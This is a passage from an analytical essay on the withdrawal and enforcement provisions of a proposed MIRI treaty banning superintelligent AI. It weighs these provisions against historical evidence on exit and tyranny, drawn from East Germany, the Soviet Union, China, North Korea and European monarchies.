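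Nobody imposed sanctions. Russia said for some years that it would not deploy such missiles first, then dropped that promise in 2025. SIPRI reports that Russia has used the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile, against Ukraine and is building a base for it in Belarus.

The American withdrawal from the INF Treaty did far more damage to that treaty than North Korea's withdrawal did to the NPT, even though the United States followed the withdrawal clause properly and North Korea did not. The NPT lost one of its nearly 190 members. The INF Treaty depended on two countries, and neither had much reason to keep to it alone. The MIRI agreement might have as many members as the NPT, but it would depend on Washington and Beijing as completely as the INF Treaty depended on Washington and Moscow.

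### A leaky ban or a coercive one

If a single ASI could kill everyone, a ban that states can freely leave could end in catastrophe the first time it fails. But the right to leave is one of the few protections a weak member has against an authority that abuses its powers. Without that right, a member that objects can only try persuasion or revolt.

North Korea already had plutonium when it left the nuclear treaty, but its first test came nearly four years later, which gave other countries time to respond. A country with large data centres could move much faster after leaving an AI ban. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, would pass the MIRI agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. In a year it could do more than a thousand times that much. Nobody knows how much computing ASI would need, but a government that left with its data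 centres intact could be far past the ceiling before diplomats could meet.

Scher and colleagues discuss this problem as "breakout time." They think that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough of them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. That makes the ban easier to live under, but it also makes it more dangerous for a country to leave, so the other members have more reason to prevent it. Stricter limits on hardware would let the members be more lenient about withdrawal.

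How well exit works as a check on an authority depends on what the authority loses when a member leaves. When the United States decided to leave the World Health Organization, the organisation lost one of its largest contributors and had to cut its budget. Under the MIRI agreement, only Council members pay for the regular budget, so the authority would lose no contributions even if fifty other members left. It would lose access to those countries' sites and some of its claim to speak for the world, but that may matter less to two superpowers than money would to an ordinary international body.

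### What Article XV demands of a state that leaves

Article XV, the withdrawal clause in the MIRI draft, uses the NPT's test of extraordinary events and supreme interests, and likewise lets the departing member judge whether it is met. The member must give twelve months' notice, rather than the NPT's three, to the Technical Body, but does not have to state its reasons. Requiring an explanation to all members, as the NPT does, would be useful because a country leaving over an abuse would have to describe the abuse publicly.

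During the twelve months, the country must help officials certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move all its chip clusters larger than 16 H100s and its advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the Council approves, or permanently disable them. According to the article, this cooperation helps the other members avoid using force. After leaving, the country can still face Protective Actions, including military strikes.

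Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the surrender of equipment goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. The closest parallel is probably a 2009 Security Council resolution, which encouraged countries that export nuclear technology to reserve the right to take it back if the buyer left the NPT. That resolution concerned goods from foreign suppliers, whereas Article XV would also apply to chips a country had designed and made itself. Article XV does not mention compensation.

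The draft's commentary cites Resolution 1718 as a precedent for keeping former members exposed to force, but it is only a partial one. All fifteen members of the Security Council, including North Korea's neighbour and ally China, approved the resolution's sanctions, and it did not authorise military action. Article XII would let any single member attack a former member on its own judgement. A treaty also cannot normally bind a state that has left it, so the former member would not have agreed to be a target, whatever the remaining members had promised one another.

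Some countries would lose far more than others by leaving. A country with no large clusters would have nothing to surrender, and would mainly lose the chance to buy AI chips. South Korea would have to give up the machines in its most advanced chip factories, and the Netherlands the equipment that much of its technology industry depends on. Bolivia left the drug convention and rejoined on better terms, but that would hardly work here, because a country would have to disable its data centres before it could start to bargain.

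A country that left would also have to give up its large clusters, while members could keep theirs at monitored sites and use them for medicine or ordinary office work. This goes further than preventing ASI requires, since inspectors could in principle keep monitoring a former member's data centres as they do everyone else's. Scher and colleagues presumably doubt that a country which had just quit would keep letting inspectors in, and North Korea's expulsion of inspectors in December 2002 supports that doubt.

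The article is weakest against the countries most able to build ASI. It sets no deadline within the twelve months for giving up the chips, so a government could keep its data centres until the last week and then expel the inspectors. If the United States gave notice, its officials would still sit on the Council meant to oversee its disarmament, and no country could force it to hand over its chips without risking nuclear war. The other states with nuclear arsenals have some of the same protection. The ban could therefore be forced on most countries but would not reliably bind the nine or so that have nuclear weapons.

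### Kill switches, licences and foreign data centres

Scher and colleagues mention three ways to make leaving harder but adopt none of them. They say their draft keeps to minimal methods of deterrence.

The United States and China could install kill switches that let each permanently shut down the other's AI clusters. This would help enforce the ban against its founders, because a superpower that tried to leave would lose its chips without anyone having to bomb them. It would also let either government wreck a large part of the other's economy in a dispute over Taiwan, and a hacker who got into the system might do the same to both.

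Manufacturers could instead build locks into all new AI chips, so that the chips would stop working unless several parties regularly approved them. If a country left, the others would withhold approval. But if every party had to approve, any one of them could switch off a hospital's computers on the other side of the world. Letting the chips run unless most parties objected would limit the harm a single hostile government could do, but a departing country would then need only a few allies to keep its data centres working.

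The third possibility is to put important data centres in other countries, whose governments could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the ban. Iran did something similar under the 2015 nuclear deal, when it shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia so that it could not quickly build a bomb. The hosts would gain influence over the founders, which might reassure smaller members, but they would also become more attractive targets for invasion.

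All three methods are less bloody than air strikes, so they are more likely to be used. A president might hesitate for months before bombing a foreign city's data centre, but could refuse to renew a licence with little deliberation. That ease is a concern for anyone who fears tyranny, especially if the same chips come to run banks, power grids and government offices.

### Is this the exit that Caplan's argument needs?

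Caplan's argument depends on there being no free country left to defeat a tyranny or make its officials doubt it. A country that left under Article XV would still exist outside the agreement, with its own army, courts, newspapers and borders, and the Council could no longer bind it by amending the agreement. It would lose the freedom to build AI but formally keep the rest of its sovereignty.

That is a much smaller loss than the one Caplan describes. If the founders tried to extend the authority's mandate to speech or migration, members could refuse by leaving, though they would lose computers as a result. The continued threat of force applies only to work on ASI. Members that stayed would keep their separate governments, so the world would still have many examples of other ways to live. Article XV, judged on its text alone, therefore does not remove the exit that Caplan's argument is about.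 Researchers in prohibited fields are an exception, since they would have almost nowhere to go.

Two things could turn the small loss into a large one. The first is dishonest enforcement. A former member would have to trust the founders to attack only on good evidence, and no court would check them. Officials who wanted to punish a country for leaving could say it was hiding a data centre, much as American officials made claims about Iraq's weapons that inspectors could not confirm. A country that had expelled inspectors would struggle to disprove the charge.

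The other is the growing usefulness of AI itself. If AI made little difference to wealth or war, a country could prosper without large clusters. But if armies and industries came to depend on it, members with monitored data centres would grow richer and stronger than countries that had left. Those outsiders would be too weak to threaten a tyranny and too poor for its officials to envy. They could perhaps rent AI from abroad over the internet, but only while the members allowed it. The later a ban started, with more capable models already in use, the more a country would lose by leaving.

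Even then, the United States and China would have to stop being rivals. As long as each could leave with its weapons, each would remain an outsider that the other could not conquer. Caplan's argument applies to the MIRI agreement mainly if one founder came to dominate the other, or if the two formed a lasting partnership against everyone else.

### Between free exit and none

The choice is less stark than it looks because a state could leave the authority without leaving the ban. A check on tyranny requires that states can leave the authority, but ASI becomes more likely mainly when they leave the ban. The designs below try to separate the two. Except where a precedent is named, they are analysis and do not come from the MIRI draft.

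One option is to let outsiders review a departure. In the 2009 resolution, the Security Council promised to take up any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay, but any of five states can veto what it proposes. A panel of judges from countries with no large AI industry might do better. It would certify that the departing state's chips were idle, and examine the evidence before anyone used force against that state. It should probably not rule on whether the state had good enough reasons to leave, since states would then need permission to exercise a right. The founders would object that judges are slow. A rule that allowed an emergency strike but required a hearing within days would partly answer that objection, though a later hearing would do little for people killed or injured in the strike.

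Suspension is a milder remedy. The members could suspend a government that obstructed inspections, taking away its vote and its access to other countries' data while its duties continued. Letting members suspend some of the authority's powers may protect better against abuse. A member with a complaint could suspend the most intrusive powers on its territory, such as interviews with scientists, for perhaps six months, while cameras and seals stayed on the large clusters. But North Korea cooperated partially in 1993 and 1994, keeping the cameras running, and still destroyed the evidence that inspectors most needed. The right to suspend would therefore have to exclude any power whose interruption could cause damage that cannot be repaired later.

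Exit by several states at once could have a stronger effect. The Genocide Convention of 1948 lapses if withdrawals leave it with fewer than sixteen members. An AI agreement could similarly dissolve the central authority if, say, a third of its members gave notice within a year. Each country's own ban on large training runs would stay in force until the countries had created a new authority. One angry government could not end the ban by leaving, but members could dissolve the authority if it abused many of them. The threshold would be hard to choose, since a founder might bribe small states to leave or to stay. Dissolving the authority also would not disarm the founders, who could keep enforcing the ban with their own forces.

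An AI ban could also let a state change its inspectors without changing the rules. Brazil and Argentina, which once suspected each other of wanting a bomb, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants, and it works alongside the IAEA. A group of countries that no longer trusted the Technical Body could form their own inspectorate, provided it met the same technical standard and let a few outside observers confirm its results. They would escape the officials they distrusted and keep their data centres. The founders would have to accept findings from people they had not appointed, which the present draft never requires.

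## East Germany: what emigration and comparison with the West did to a dictatorship

When a state leaves a treaty, its people leave too, whether or not they agree. Somin's case against world government is instead about individuals who emigrate, and Caplan's is about officials who notice that foreigners live better. East Germany is a good test of both arguments because it bordered a free and much richer country with the same language, which gave citizenship to every East German who arrived. Emigration contributed a lot to the dictatorship's fall, but the dictatorship lasted forty years, and for most of that time the departures probably made it more secure.

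### Three million departures and a wall

At least three million people moved from East to West Germany between 1945 and August 1961, according to *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (Lueders, 2025). East Germany had about 18 million people at its founding in 1949. In its first few years it lost about 250,000 people a year, most of them young and well educated.

The government made emigration illegal in 1952 and fortified its border with West Germany, but people could still travel to East Berlin and cross into West Berlin. The Berlin Wall closed that route in August 1961. Departures fell to between 25,000 and 40,000 a year, and the government mostly decided who could leave.

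Somin argues that governments which might lose people have a reason to treat them well. East Germany's leaders had that reason, but they built a wall to keep people in. Lueders cites data showing that 79 per cent of today's autocracies also restrict their citizens' travel abroad, compared with 4 per cent of democracies. Better opportunities abroad can make repression worse. The political scientists Horz and Marbach found that as economic opportunities in West Germany improved, East Germany imprisoned more people for trying to cross the border.

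### Why exit usually weakens protest

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people whom an organisation or a country serves badly can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He thought exit usually weakens voice, because the people most willing to complain are often the first to go.

Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats this as a simple game in which a government and its citizens divide benefits worth 1, and the government gets nothing if the citizens leave. If the citizens stay silent, the government needs to give them only as much as they would get abroad. If they organise, they can bargain for that amount plus half of what remains.

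When leaving is worth 0.2 to the citizens, they get 0.2 by staying silent and 0.6 by organising, a gain of 0.4. When leaving is worth 0.6, they get 0.6 by staying silent and 0.8 by organising, a gain of only 0.2. If the lost jobs and prison sentences that follow organising take away 0.3, they will protest in the first case and keep quiet in the second. But the quiet citizens are better off, with 0.6 rather than the 0.3 that the protesters have left. In this model, easy exit improves people's lives and makes them less likely to revolt. That supports Somin's point about good treatment, but not the idea that emigration overthrows governments.

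East Germany's rulers expelled some well-known critics, such as the singer Wolf Biermann in 1976. Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, studied more than 20,000 pages of emigration applications and found that active opponents were more likely to get permission to leave, but also more likely to be punished for applying. Leaving was easier for pensioners and harder for professionals.

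This policy later caused the government new problems. In 1983, under pressure from West Germany and the Soviet Union, the East German government let people with relatives abroad apply to leave. Over the next two years, about 65,200 more people left than would have at the earlier rate. Lueders compared counties that lost many people with counties that lost few. Ordinary crime fell by about 9 per cent in the high-emigration counties, which suggests that the government had got rid of some people it considered troublemakers. But attempts to cross the border illegally more than tripled there. The people left behind now had friends in the West, and had seen that defying the authorities could get a person out. Officials complained in an internal report that each permitted departure usually produced one or two new applicants.

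### How exit and protest combined in 1989

Hungary began to open its border with Austria in May 1989. That summer thousands of East Germans on holiday in Hungary slipped across, while others moved into the West German embassies in Prague, Warsaw and Budapest and refused to leave. On 11 September Hungary let East Germans cross freely, suspending a 1969 agreement in which it had promised to stop them. At the end of the month the East German government agreed to let the people in the Prague embassy go to West Germany, but insisted that their trains pass through East Germany. In Dresden, crowds who wanted to board the trains fought with the police.

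People in Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row from 25 September. Some chanted "We want out", and others answered "We're staying here". On 9 October about 70,000 people marched, and the security forces did not shoot. The party replaced its leader, Erich Honecker, nine days later, and by 6 November the Leipzig march had grown to more than 300,000.

On 9 November the government tried to calm the country by allowing people to emigrate directly. Its spokesman mistakenly told journalists that the new rules applied at once, crowds went to the Berlin checkpoints, and the guards let them through. In a free election the following March, three-quarters of voters chose parties that wanted to join West Germany. East Germany ceased to exist on 3 October 1990.

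Hirschman had expected exit and protest to work against each other. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), he revised the theory to explain why they had reinforced each other in 1989. The government's failure to stop the flight showed everyone that its authority was collapsing, so protest looked less dangerous. The departures also upset people who wanted to stay and reform the country, and many of them spoke up. Gehlbach adds that East Germans could rarely discuss politics openly, so the queues of people leaving may have shown them how many of their neighbours were also unhappy.

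The sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim tested the relationship in 2003 by comparing emigration and protest in different parts of East Germany. Gehlbach reports that places with more emigration had more protest up to a point, beyond which more emigration went with less protest. A few departures may encourage the neighbours to protest, while a great many leave too few people to march. A local grievance that caused both emigration and protest could be a simpler explanation for why they rose together. The decline in protest at high levels of emigration is harder to explain that way, and fits Hirschman's original theory.

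Emigration helped bring the regime down when it was sudden, public and outside the government's control. The controlled emigration of the previous decades had mostly removed opponents. A tyranny that let a few thousand critics leave each year might therefore last longer than one that let nobody leave.

### What Western television did

West German television reached most of East Germany, but distance and hills kept it out of most of the Dresden district. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used this difference to study how the broadcasts affected people's opinions. They drew on once-secret surveys in which an East German youth institute questioned 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in the winter of 1988–89. In the Dresden district, 64 per cent of respondents never watched Western television, compared with 2 per cent in the other districts.

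Kern and Hainmueller compared Dresden with the other districts instead of comparing viewers with non-viewers, which would be misleading because people who dislike their government may be keener to watch foreign television. In the simplest version of their calculation, they divided the difference in opinions by the difference in viewing to get the effect on people who watched only because the signal reached them. This result is valid if Dresden did not differ politically for some other reason. Dresden looked similar to the other districts on 24 social and economic measures, and had voted much like them in 1946, before Western television existed.

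Western television made young people more content with the regime, raising their agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by about 0.2 to 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Kern and Hainmueller describe this as an increase of 11 to 15 per cent, though it is nearer 7 to 9 per cent of the average answers. Applications to emigrate fit this pattern. Within the Dresden district, people in counties without a Western signal applied more than twice as often as people in counties with at least partial reception.

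The most likely explanation is that viewers watched for fun. West German television made them much more satisfied with their leisure, in a country with few restaurants, cinemas or clubs. It may also have made West Germany look less attractive by showing crime and unemployment, but the evidence for that is weaker. East German officials eventually noticed the benefit. In the town of Weissenberg, local officials pleaded for residents to be allowed to keep an illegal satellite dish, and reported that everyone there who had applied to emigrate had withdrawn the application. The officials had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but in August 1988 the party leadership legalised nearly all private dishes.

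Western television also seems to have done little to spread the protests of 1989, even though its news programmes showed them. Kern compared areas with and without reception and concluded that the broadcasts had not helped the protests spread, according to The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011). Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern likewise found no evidence that television played an important part in mobilising people (*How did West German TV affect East German protests?*). They warn that researchers still know too little to say whether mass media help or hinder protest under other dictatorships.

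### What visitors did

Visits from West Germans had the opposite effect. In 1972 East Germany agreed to make such visits easier, and simplified the procedure further for districts near the border. *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes* (Stegmann 2018) compared districts just inside this zone with similar ones just outside it. The districts inside had 13.5 per cent more visitors. In 1989 they had 25 per cent more days of protest, and in the election of March 1990 the renamed Communist party's share of the vote was 9.6 per cent lower there.

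Every district in Stegmann's comparison could receive Western television, so the visits had an effect beyond that of the broadcasts. A visiting cousin can answer questions about wages and rent, and is harder to dismiss as propaganda than a broadcast. People inside the zone also cared less about duty and hard work, two virtues the party promoted. The differences were greatest among age groups likely to have friends or relatives in the West.

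Protest was a quarter higher in the zone, which is a surprisingly large effect for a modest increase in visits, so the zone may have differed in some way that Stegmann did not measure. But the two sides of the boundary had voted alike in 1946 and protested at similar levels in the 1953 uprising, which makes a long-standing political difference less likely.

### What is left of the comparison argument

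The television study counts against Caplan's claim that comparison with richer countries undermines a tyranny. East Germans could compare the two systems on television every evening, and many became more content. By the 1960s many members of the ruling party were watching too. The officials who matter most to Caplan's argument had therefore known for decades how West Germans lived, but Honecker still refused to reform.

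The study measures what television added to what people in Dresden already knew about the West, so it doesn't show that comparison makes no difference. They knew the West was richer because they had relatives there who sent them parcels. East German households as a whole received around 25 million Western parcels a year. Under a world government, people could get such knowledge only from history books, and no experiment in East Germany could show what effect that would have.

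Comparison with the West also gave people a goal once the regime weakened. Many of the dissidents who negotiated with the government in December 1989 wanted reformed socialism, but most voters wanted what West Germans had. An isolated population might have overthrown its rulers and then accepted another version of the same system. On this evidence, comparison with other countries influences what replaces a dictatorship more than it helps start the dictatorship's fall.

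Caplan could reply that the officials who mattered were in Moscow, and that their loss of faith decided East Germany's fate. He would then need to explain why a new generation of Soviet leaders changed course, and he would be conceding that comparison with the West did not end the regime through its effect on officials in East Berlin.

### Soviet troops and Western money

The Soviet army put the East German communists in power and kept them there. When workers rose against the government in June 1953, Soviet tanks crushed the revolt. More than 300,000 Soviet soldiers were still in the country in 1989, but they stayed in their barracks during that year's protests. Moscow had let communist rule end in Poland that year and had not stopped reform in Hungary. Mikhail Gorbachev publicly supported change when he visited East Berlin in October. Gehlbach thinks this may have been enough to convince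 East Germans that protest had become safer.

West Germany had also helped the regime survive. In the early 1980s East Germany was close to bankruptcy, and West Germany arranged two loans of about a billion marks each. In return, East Germany eased travel between the two countries and allowed more emigration. These concessions helped tens of thousands of people leave, but the money may have kept the regime in power for several more years.

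Outside powers therefore did as much to preserve this dictatorship as to end it. East Germany is also an imperfect model for a world tyranny, because its rulers depended on a patron who could abandon them. A world government would have none. Its provincial governors might be in Honecker's position, but they would fall only if the central government lost the will to support them.

### Tyrannies that foreign armies ended

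Foreign armies ended some of the worst regimes directly. The Khmer Rouge took power in Cambodia in April 1975, emptied the cities and forced people to work in the fields. In less than four years, between 1.5 and 2 million of the country's roughly 8 million people were killed or died of hunger and disease. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and took the capital within two weeks. No uprising inside Cambodia had come close to removing the regime.

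Rivalry between states saved Cambodians from the Khmer Rouge, but it also protected the Khmer Rouge afterwards. Vietnam invaded mainly because the Khmer Rouge had been raiding its territory, and it installed another one-party government, though a far less murderous one. China attacked Vietnam in response. The deposed regime kept Cambodia's UN seat for years with the support of China and the United States, which both wanted to weaken Vietnam and its Soviet ally.

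Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge both attacked the countries that destroyed them. A tyrant who left neighbouring countries alone would have much less to fear from foreign armies, and one with nuclear weapons would have even less. Caplan's Econlib post on Orwell describes the fact that nobody invades a nuclear power as one of the top laws of modern geopolitics. A world without outside armies would lose a protection that has worked occasionally, with terrible loss of life, and mostly against reckless rulers.

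### Enemies as an excuse

Rulers also benefit from foreign rivals. Caplan argues in the same post that totalitarian governments stay in power largely by making their subjects fear external enemies. East Germany officially called the Berlin Wall an "anti-fascist protection rampart", as if its purpose were to keep West Germans out.

If that is how such regimes survive, tyranny might be harder for a world government. In a comment on an earlier post by Caplan at Econlib (2005), a reader called Herb Kahler argued that a would-be world despot would have no foreign enemy to blame and so would lose the usual excuse for taking extraordinary powers.

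Despots without foreign enemies can still find enemies at home, as another reader pointed out under the Orwell post. Stalin's purges, for example, targeted supposed traitors inside the party. A despot who had captured a ban authority would have a better excuse than foreign enemies, because somebody might always be building ASI in secret, and failure to find a laboratory would not prove that there was none.

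### Did Europe's divisions limit its rulers?

Some historians see benefits from rivalry between states over a much longer period. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel argues that Europe benefited because nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire. Emperors repeatedly reunited China, but after Rome fell no ruler again controlled most of Europe. Europe's kings had to compete with one another, and to pay for their wars they bargained with nobles, towns and merchants, giving them rights in exchange for taxes.

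Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), emphasises the movement of people and ideas. Thinkers who offended one ruler could move to another country, as the philosopher John Locke did when he fled from England to the Dutch Republic in 1683. Printers in one state could publish what censors had banned in another. Europe's scholars also wrote to each other across borders, so an idea that survived in one country could spread to the rest, and no single government could stop it.

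The economic historian Philip Hoffman doubts that division alone explains Europe's path. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), he points out that eighteenth-century India also had rival states constantly at war, but its military technology developed more slowly than Europe's. The German historian Otto Hintze made an argument in 1906 that is more damaging to the idea that rivalry protects liberty. He argued that the threat of war on land encouraged continental states such as Prussia to build standing armies and powerful monarchies, while England, protected by the sea, needed less of both.

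Scheidel and Mokyr also mainly try to explain economic growth, not the end of dictatorships. Europe's divisions did not prevent Hitler or Stalin from taking power, and competition between European states contributed to two world wars. But the divisions reliably left people somewhere else to go. Locke and the East Germans who left were both able to escape because their rulers did not control the places they reached.

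### What a ban authority would remove

A ban on ASI would have to stop researchers in prohibited fields from escaping this way, which would give governments a reason to control where those researchers travel. A dictatorship could use this as an excuse to require exit visas for engineers in general, much as East Germany was reluctant to let its professionals leave.

Most other people could still emigrate and receive visitors from abroad. Member states would also keep their own armies, so a neighbour willing to fight could still remove a regime like the Khmer Rouge.

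A more likely danger is that the authority's leading members would protect dictators who cooperated with it. A revolution might leave a large data centre unguarded for weeks, so Washington and Beijing might prefer a brutal government to an uprising whose leaders they did not know, as long as that government admitted inspectors. None of the safeguards in the MIRI draft deals with foreign help for a regime losing control of its people. Such help could keep many separate dictatorships in power without creating a world government.

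Closing off exit altogether would require every government to stop its neighbours' citizens from escaping. The communist states of Eastern Europe had such an arrangement, and it collapsed when Hungary decided that good relations with the West mattered more than its promise to East Germany. A worldwide version would need the lasting cooperation of nearly two hundred governments, any of which could do what Hungary did. A ban authority could prevent that only by taking control of their borders, police and foreign policy, which would make it the general world government that Caplan and Somin fear.

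## The Soviet Union, China and North Korea: could a tyranny last without more advanced AI?

The Soviet Union became much less brutal soon after Stalin died in 1953, and China did soon after Mao died in 1976, though no foreign army was near either capital. Foreign pressure, which mattered so much in East Germany, cannot explain all of this change. Even with no neighbours, a world tyranny would have a ruler who grows old, so it would face the succession problem. It would also have an information problem, because people are afraid to tell a dictator the truth. If rulers need advanced AI to solve these two problems, a ban on it would make permanent tyranny less likely.

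### Why terror eased after Stalin and Mao

Three weeks after Stalin's death, his successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million of the roughly 2.5 million people in Soviet camps. That December they executed the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria. After that, leaders who lost power struggles usually survived. Party colleagues forced out Georgy Malenkov in 1955 and Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and both lived for years afterwards.

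Caplan thinks such leaders softened the system largely because they compared it with richer countries. A simpler explanation is that the terror had threatened them too. Stalin had sent the wife of Molotov, one of his closest colleagues, into exile. Mao had purged Deng Xiaoping twice, and Deng's son was paralysed after Red Guards persecuted him. Officials who remember this have good reason to want some limits on the next leader, and the same would be true under a world government.

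But nothing guaranteed that a reformer would win. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, disputes the usual view of how Khrushchev and Deng came to power, arguing that personal prestige, manipulation and control of the army and police mattered more than policies. Caplan, in Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, thinks China was "amazingly lucky" to get a pragmatist like Deng and not a second Maoist fanatic. In his view, revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, and the prospects are bleak until the founding generation dies.

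A change of leader gives a tyranny a chance to soften, but a later leader can reverse the gains. Leonid Brezhnev undid much of Khrushchev's liberalisation. Deng introduced term limits and a more collective leadership to make future successions orderly, and Prospect notes that Xi Jinping has abandoned both. In Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), the political scientist Minxin Pei describes China as totalitarian again. Pei thinks China had a real chance, though under 50 per cent, of a milder system in October 1987, when the party leadership could have given the reformer Zhao Ziyang more authority.

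### Most regimes outlive their dictators

The death of a dictator seldom ends a dictatorship. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, studied all 79 dictators who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. In their summary for Good Authority, a political science website, they report that the regime was still in power a year later in 87 per cent of cases and five years later in 76 per cent. When a dictator left for another reason, such as a coup, a revolt or a term limit, the figures were 43 and 32 per cent.

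These figures do not mean that a natural death makes a regime stable. Dictators who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for the others, so most had already defeated their rivals. The officials they left behind had chosen to support them and wanted to keep their privileges, so they had a reason to agree quickly on a successor.

Strong institutions also helped dictatorships survive. Only 6 per cent of dictatorships with strong institutions, such as a ruling party, collapsed when the leader died, compared with 22 per cent of those built around one person. But a regime that changed leaders every 25 years, with a 6 per cent chance of collapse each time, would have only about a 29 per cent chance of lasting five centuries and an 8 per cent chance of lasting ten. The 6 per cent figure comes from a world of many rival states, so a world government might collapse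 less often.

The fall of a regime does not necessarily bring freedom either. Geddes, Wright and Frantz compiled data on 280 autocratic regimes in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* and found that about half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another.

Caplan's argument is about whether a regime stays totalitarian, which is different from whether it stays in power. The Soviet Communist Party kept power for 38 years after Stalin died, and the Chinese party has kept it for 50 years since Mao died. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz would count both deaths as cases of continuity, although millions of people's lives improved afterward.

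*After Putin* (2022), by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, comes closer to measuring this change. It covers 181 leaders of 123 authoritarian regimes between 1992 and 2019. A year after a leader who had ruled for at least twenty years left office, the same regime was still in power in 45 per cent of cases, a new autocracy had replaced it in 31 per cent, and the country was a democracy in 24 per cent. Yet repression tended to ease over the next five years, most of all after long-serving leaders who had concentrated power in their own hands. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest that this may partly be a return to normal, because such leaders usually become more repressive towards the end. Most of these regimes were never totalitarian, so the pattern is only indirect evidence about a regime like Stalin's.

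### What kings and the Kim family did about succession

A dictator who names an heir creates a rival with a motive to take over early. If he names nobody, his supporters have less reason to stay loyal as he ages, because they cannot tell who will reward them later. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) tests whether letting the eldest son inherit automatically solves this problem. Under that rule, supporters know who will rule next, and the heir is usually young enough to wait.

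They collected data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eldest son inherits | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years |
| Election, mainly by the elite | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years |
| Ruler's brother inherits | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years |

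Strong kings may simply have been better at imposing a rule that favoured their sons. To check, Kokkonen and Sundell compared different periods within the same country, and still found that a king's risk of being deposed was about two-thirds lower in periods when the eldest son inherited the throne than when kings were elected. Kings succeeded by their brothers were at least four times as likely to be deposed as kings succeeded by their sons. Inheritance by the eldest son sometimes put incompetent people on the throne, and states that used it seem to have been more vulnerable to foreign enemies at first, but a world government would have no foreign enemies to exploit a weak heir.

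North Korea's rulers come much closer to controlling their subjects' whole lives than European kings did. Kim Il Sung spent many years preparing his son Kim Jong Il for power, and Kim Jong Il took over in 1994. Kim Jong Un followed in 2011, while still in his twenties, and had his powerful uncle executed two years later. Kim Jong Un's daughter, who is about 13, now appears beside him at military events, and South Korea's intelligence service considers her the likely heir.

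North Korea loosened somewhat in the 1990s, when famine destroyed the rationing system and people survived by trading in unofficial markets. Kim Jong Un has since tightened control. A 2020 law allows the death penalty for distributing South Korean films and music, and in September 2025 the UN human rights office reported that surveillance had become more pervasive over the previous decade.

North Korea is the best evidence that a totalitarian regime can survive changes of leader without advanced AI. A reader of Bet On It doubted that family succession would keep working, because a ruler's talent for brutality may not pass to his children and a family offers few candidates. North Korea has had only two successions, which is too few to settle the matter. It also depends on China for most of its trade and has had Chinese protection for most of its history, so it does not show that such a regime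 could support itself.

Some monarchies have lasted much longer. Korea's Joseon dynasty ruled for more than five centuries, and a reader of Caplan's 2005 post at Econlib cited ancient Egypt as a totalitarian state that lasted for thousands of years without outside pressure to change. But Egypt broke apart several times, and neither state could monitor what most of its villagers said or believed. These examples are therefore much better evidence that a dynasty can last a long time without AI than that totalitarianism can.

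### The harvests that existed only on paper

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years and put its farmers into giant communes. He promoted officials who supported it and punished those who urged caution. Local officials were soon competing to report impossibly large harvests. That September, officials in Guangdong claimed a rice harvest of 60,437 jin per mu, or about 450 tonnes per hectare, roughly sixty times China's average today.

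*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) lists 22 provinces that exaggerated their 1958 harvest to the central government. Jilin added 13 per cent, Sichuan doubled its real figure, and Shandong reported about four times what it had grown. The leaders in Beijing started to worry about having too much grain, so in 1959 they cut the area planted with it by about a tenth and exported 4.2 million tonnes, the most in two decades. The famine that followed killed an estimated 16 to 30 million people.

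Fan and colleagues inferred what Chinese officials knew about the famine from where they sent grain. The central government decided how much grain each province had to hand over, and provincial officials decided how much to return to hungry villages. By 1959 provincial officials were returning more grain where the famine was worse, which suggests they knew about it, but the central government did not start to favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

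Rigid planning, as well as lies, contributed to the failure. Meng, Qian and Yared (2010), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, calculate that China grew almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive, yet more people died in the regions that produced more per head. They attribute this to a planning system that could not easily collect or respond to new information. Suppose two regions each need 100 units of grain. One expects to harvest 200 and must hand over 100, and the other expects 120 and must hand over 20. If both harvests fall by a fifth and the quotas stay the same, the first region keeps 60 units and the second keeps 76, so the more productive region starves more.

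Mao also rejected warnings. When his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a new purge. The historian Frank Dikötter argues in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010) that the leadership knew a good deal about the suffering. If so, Fan and colleagues may overestimate how much of the delay ignorance caused. But they do think Mao failed to discount the flattering reports because he wanted to believe them.

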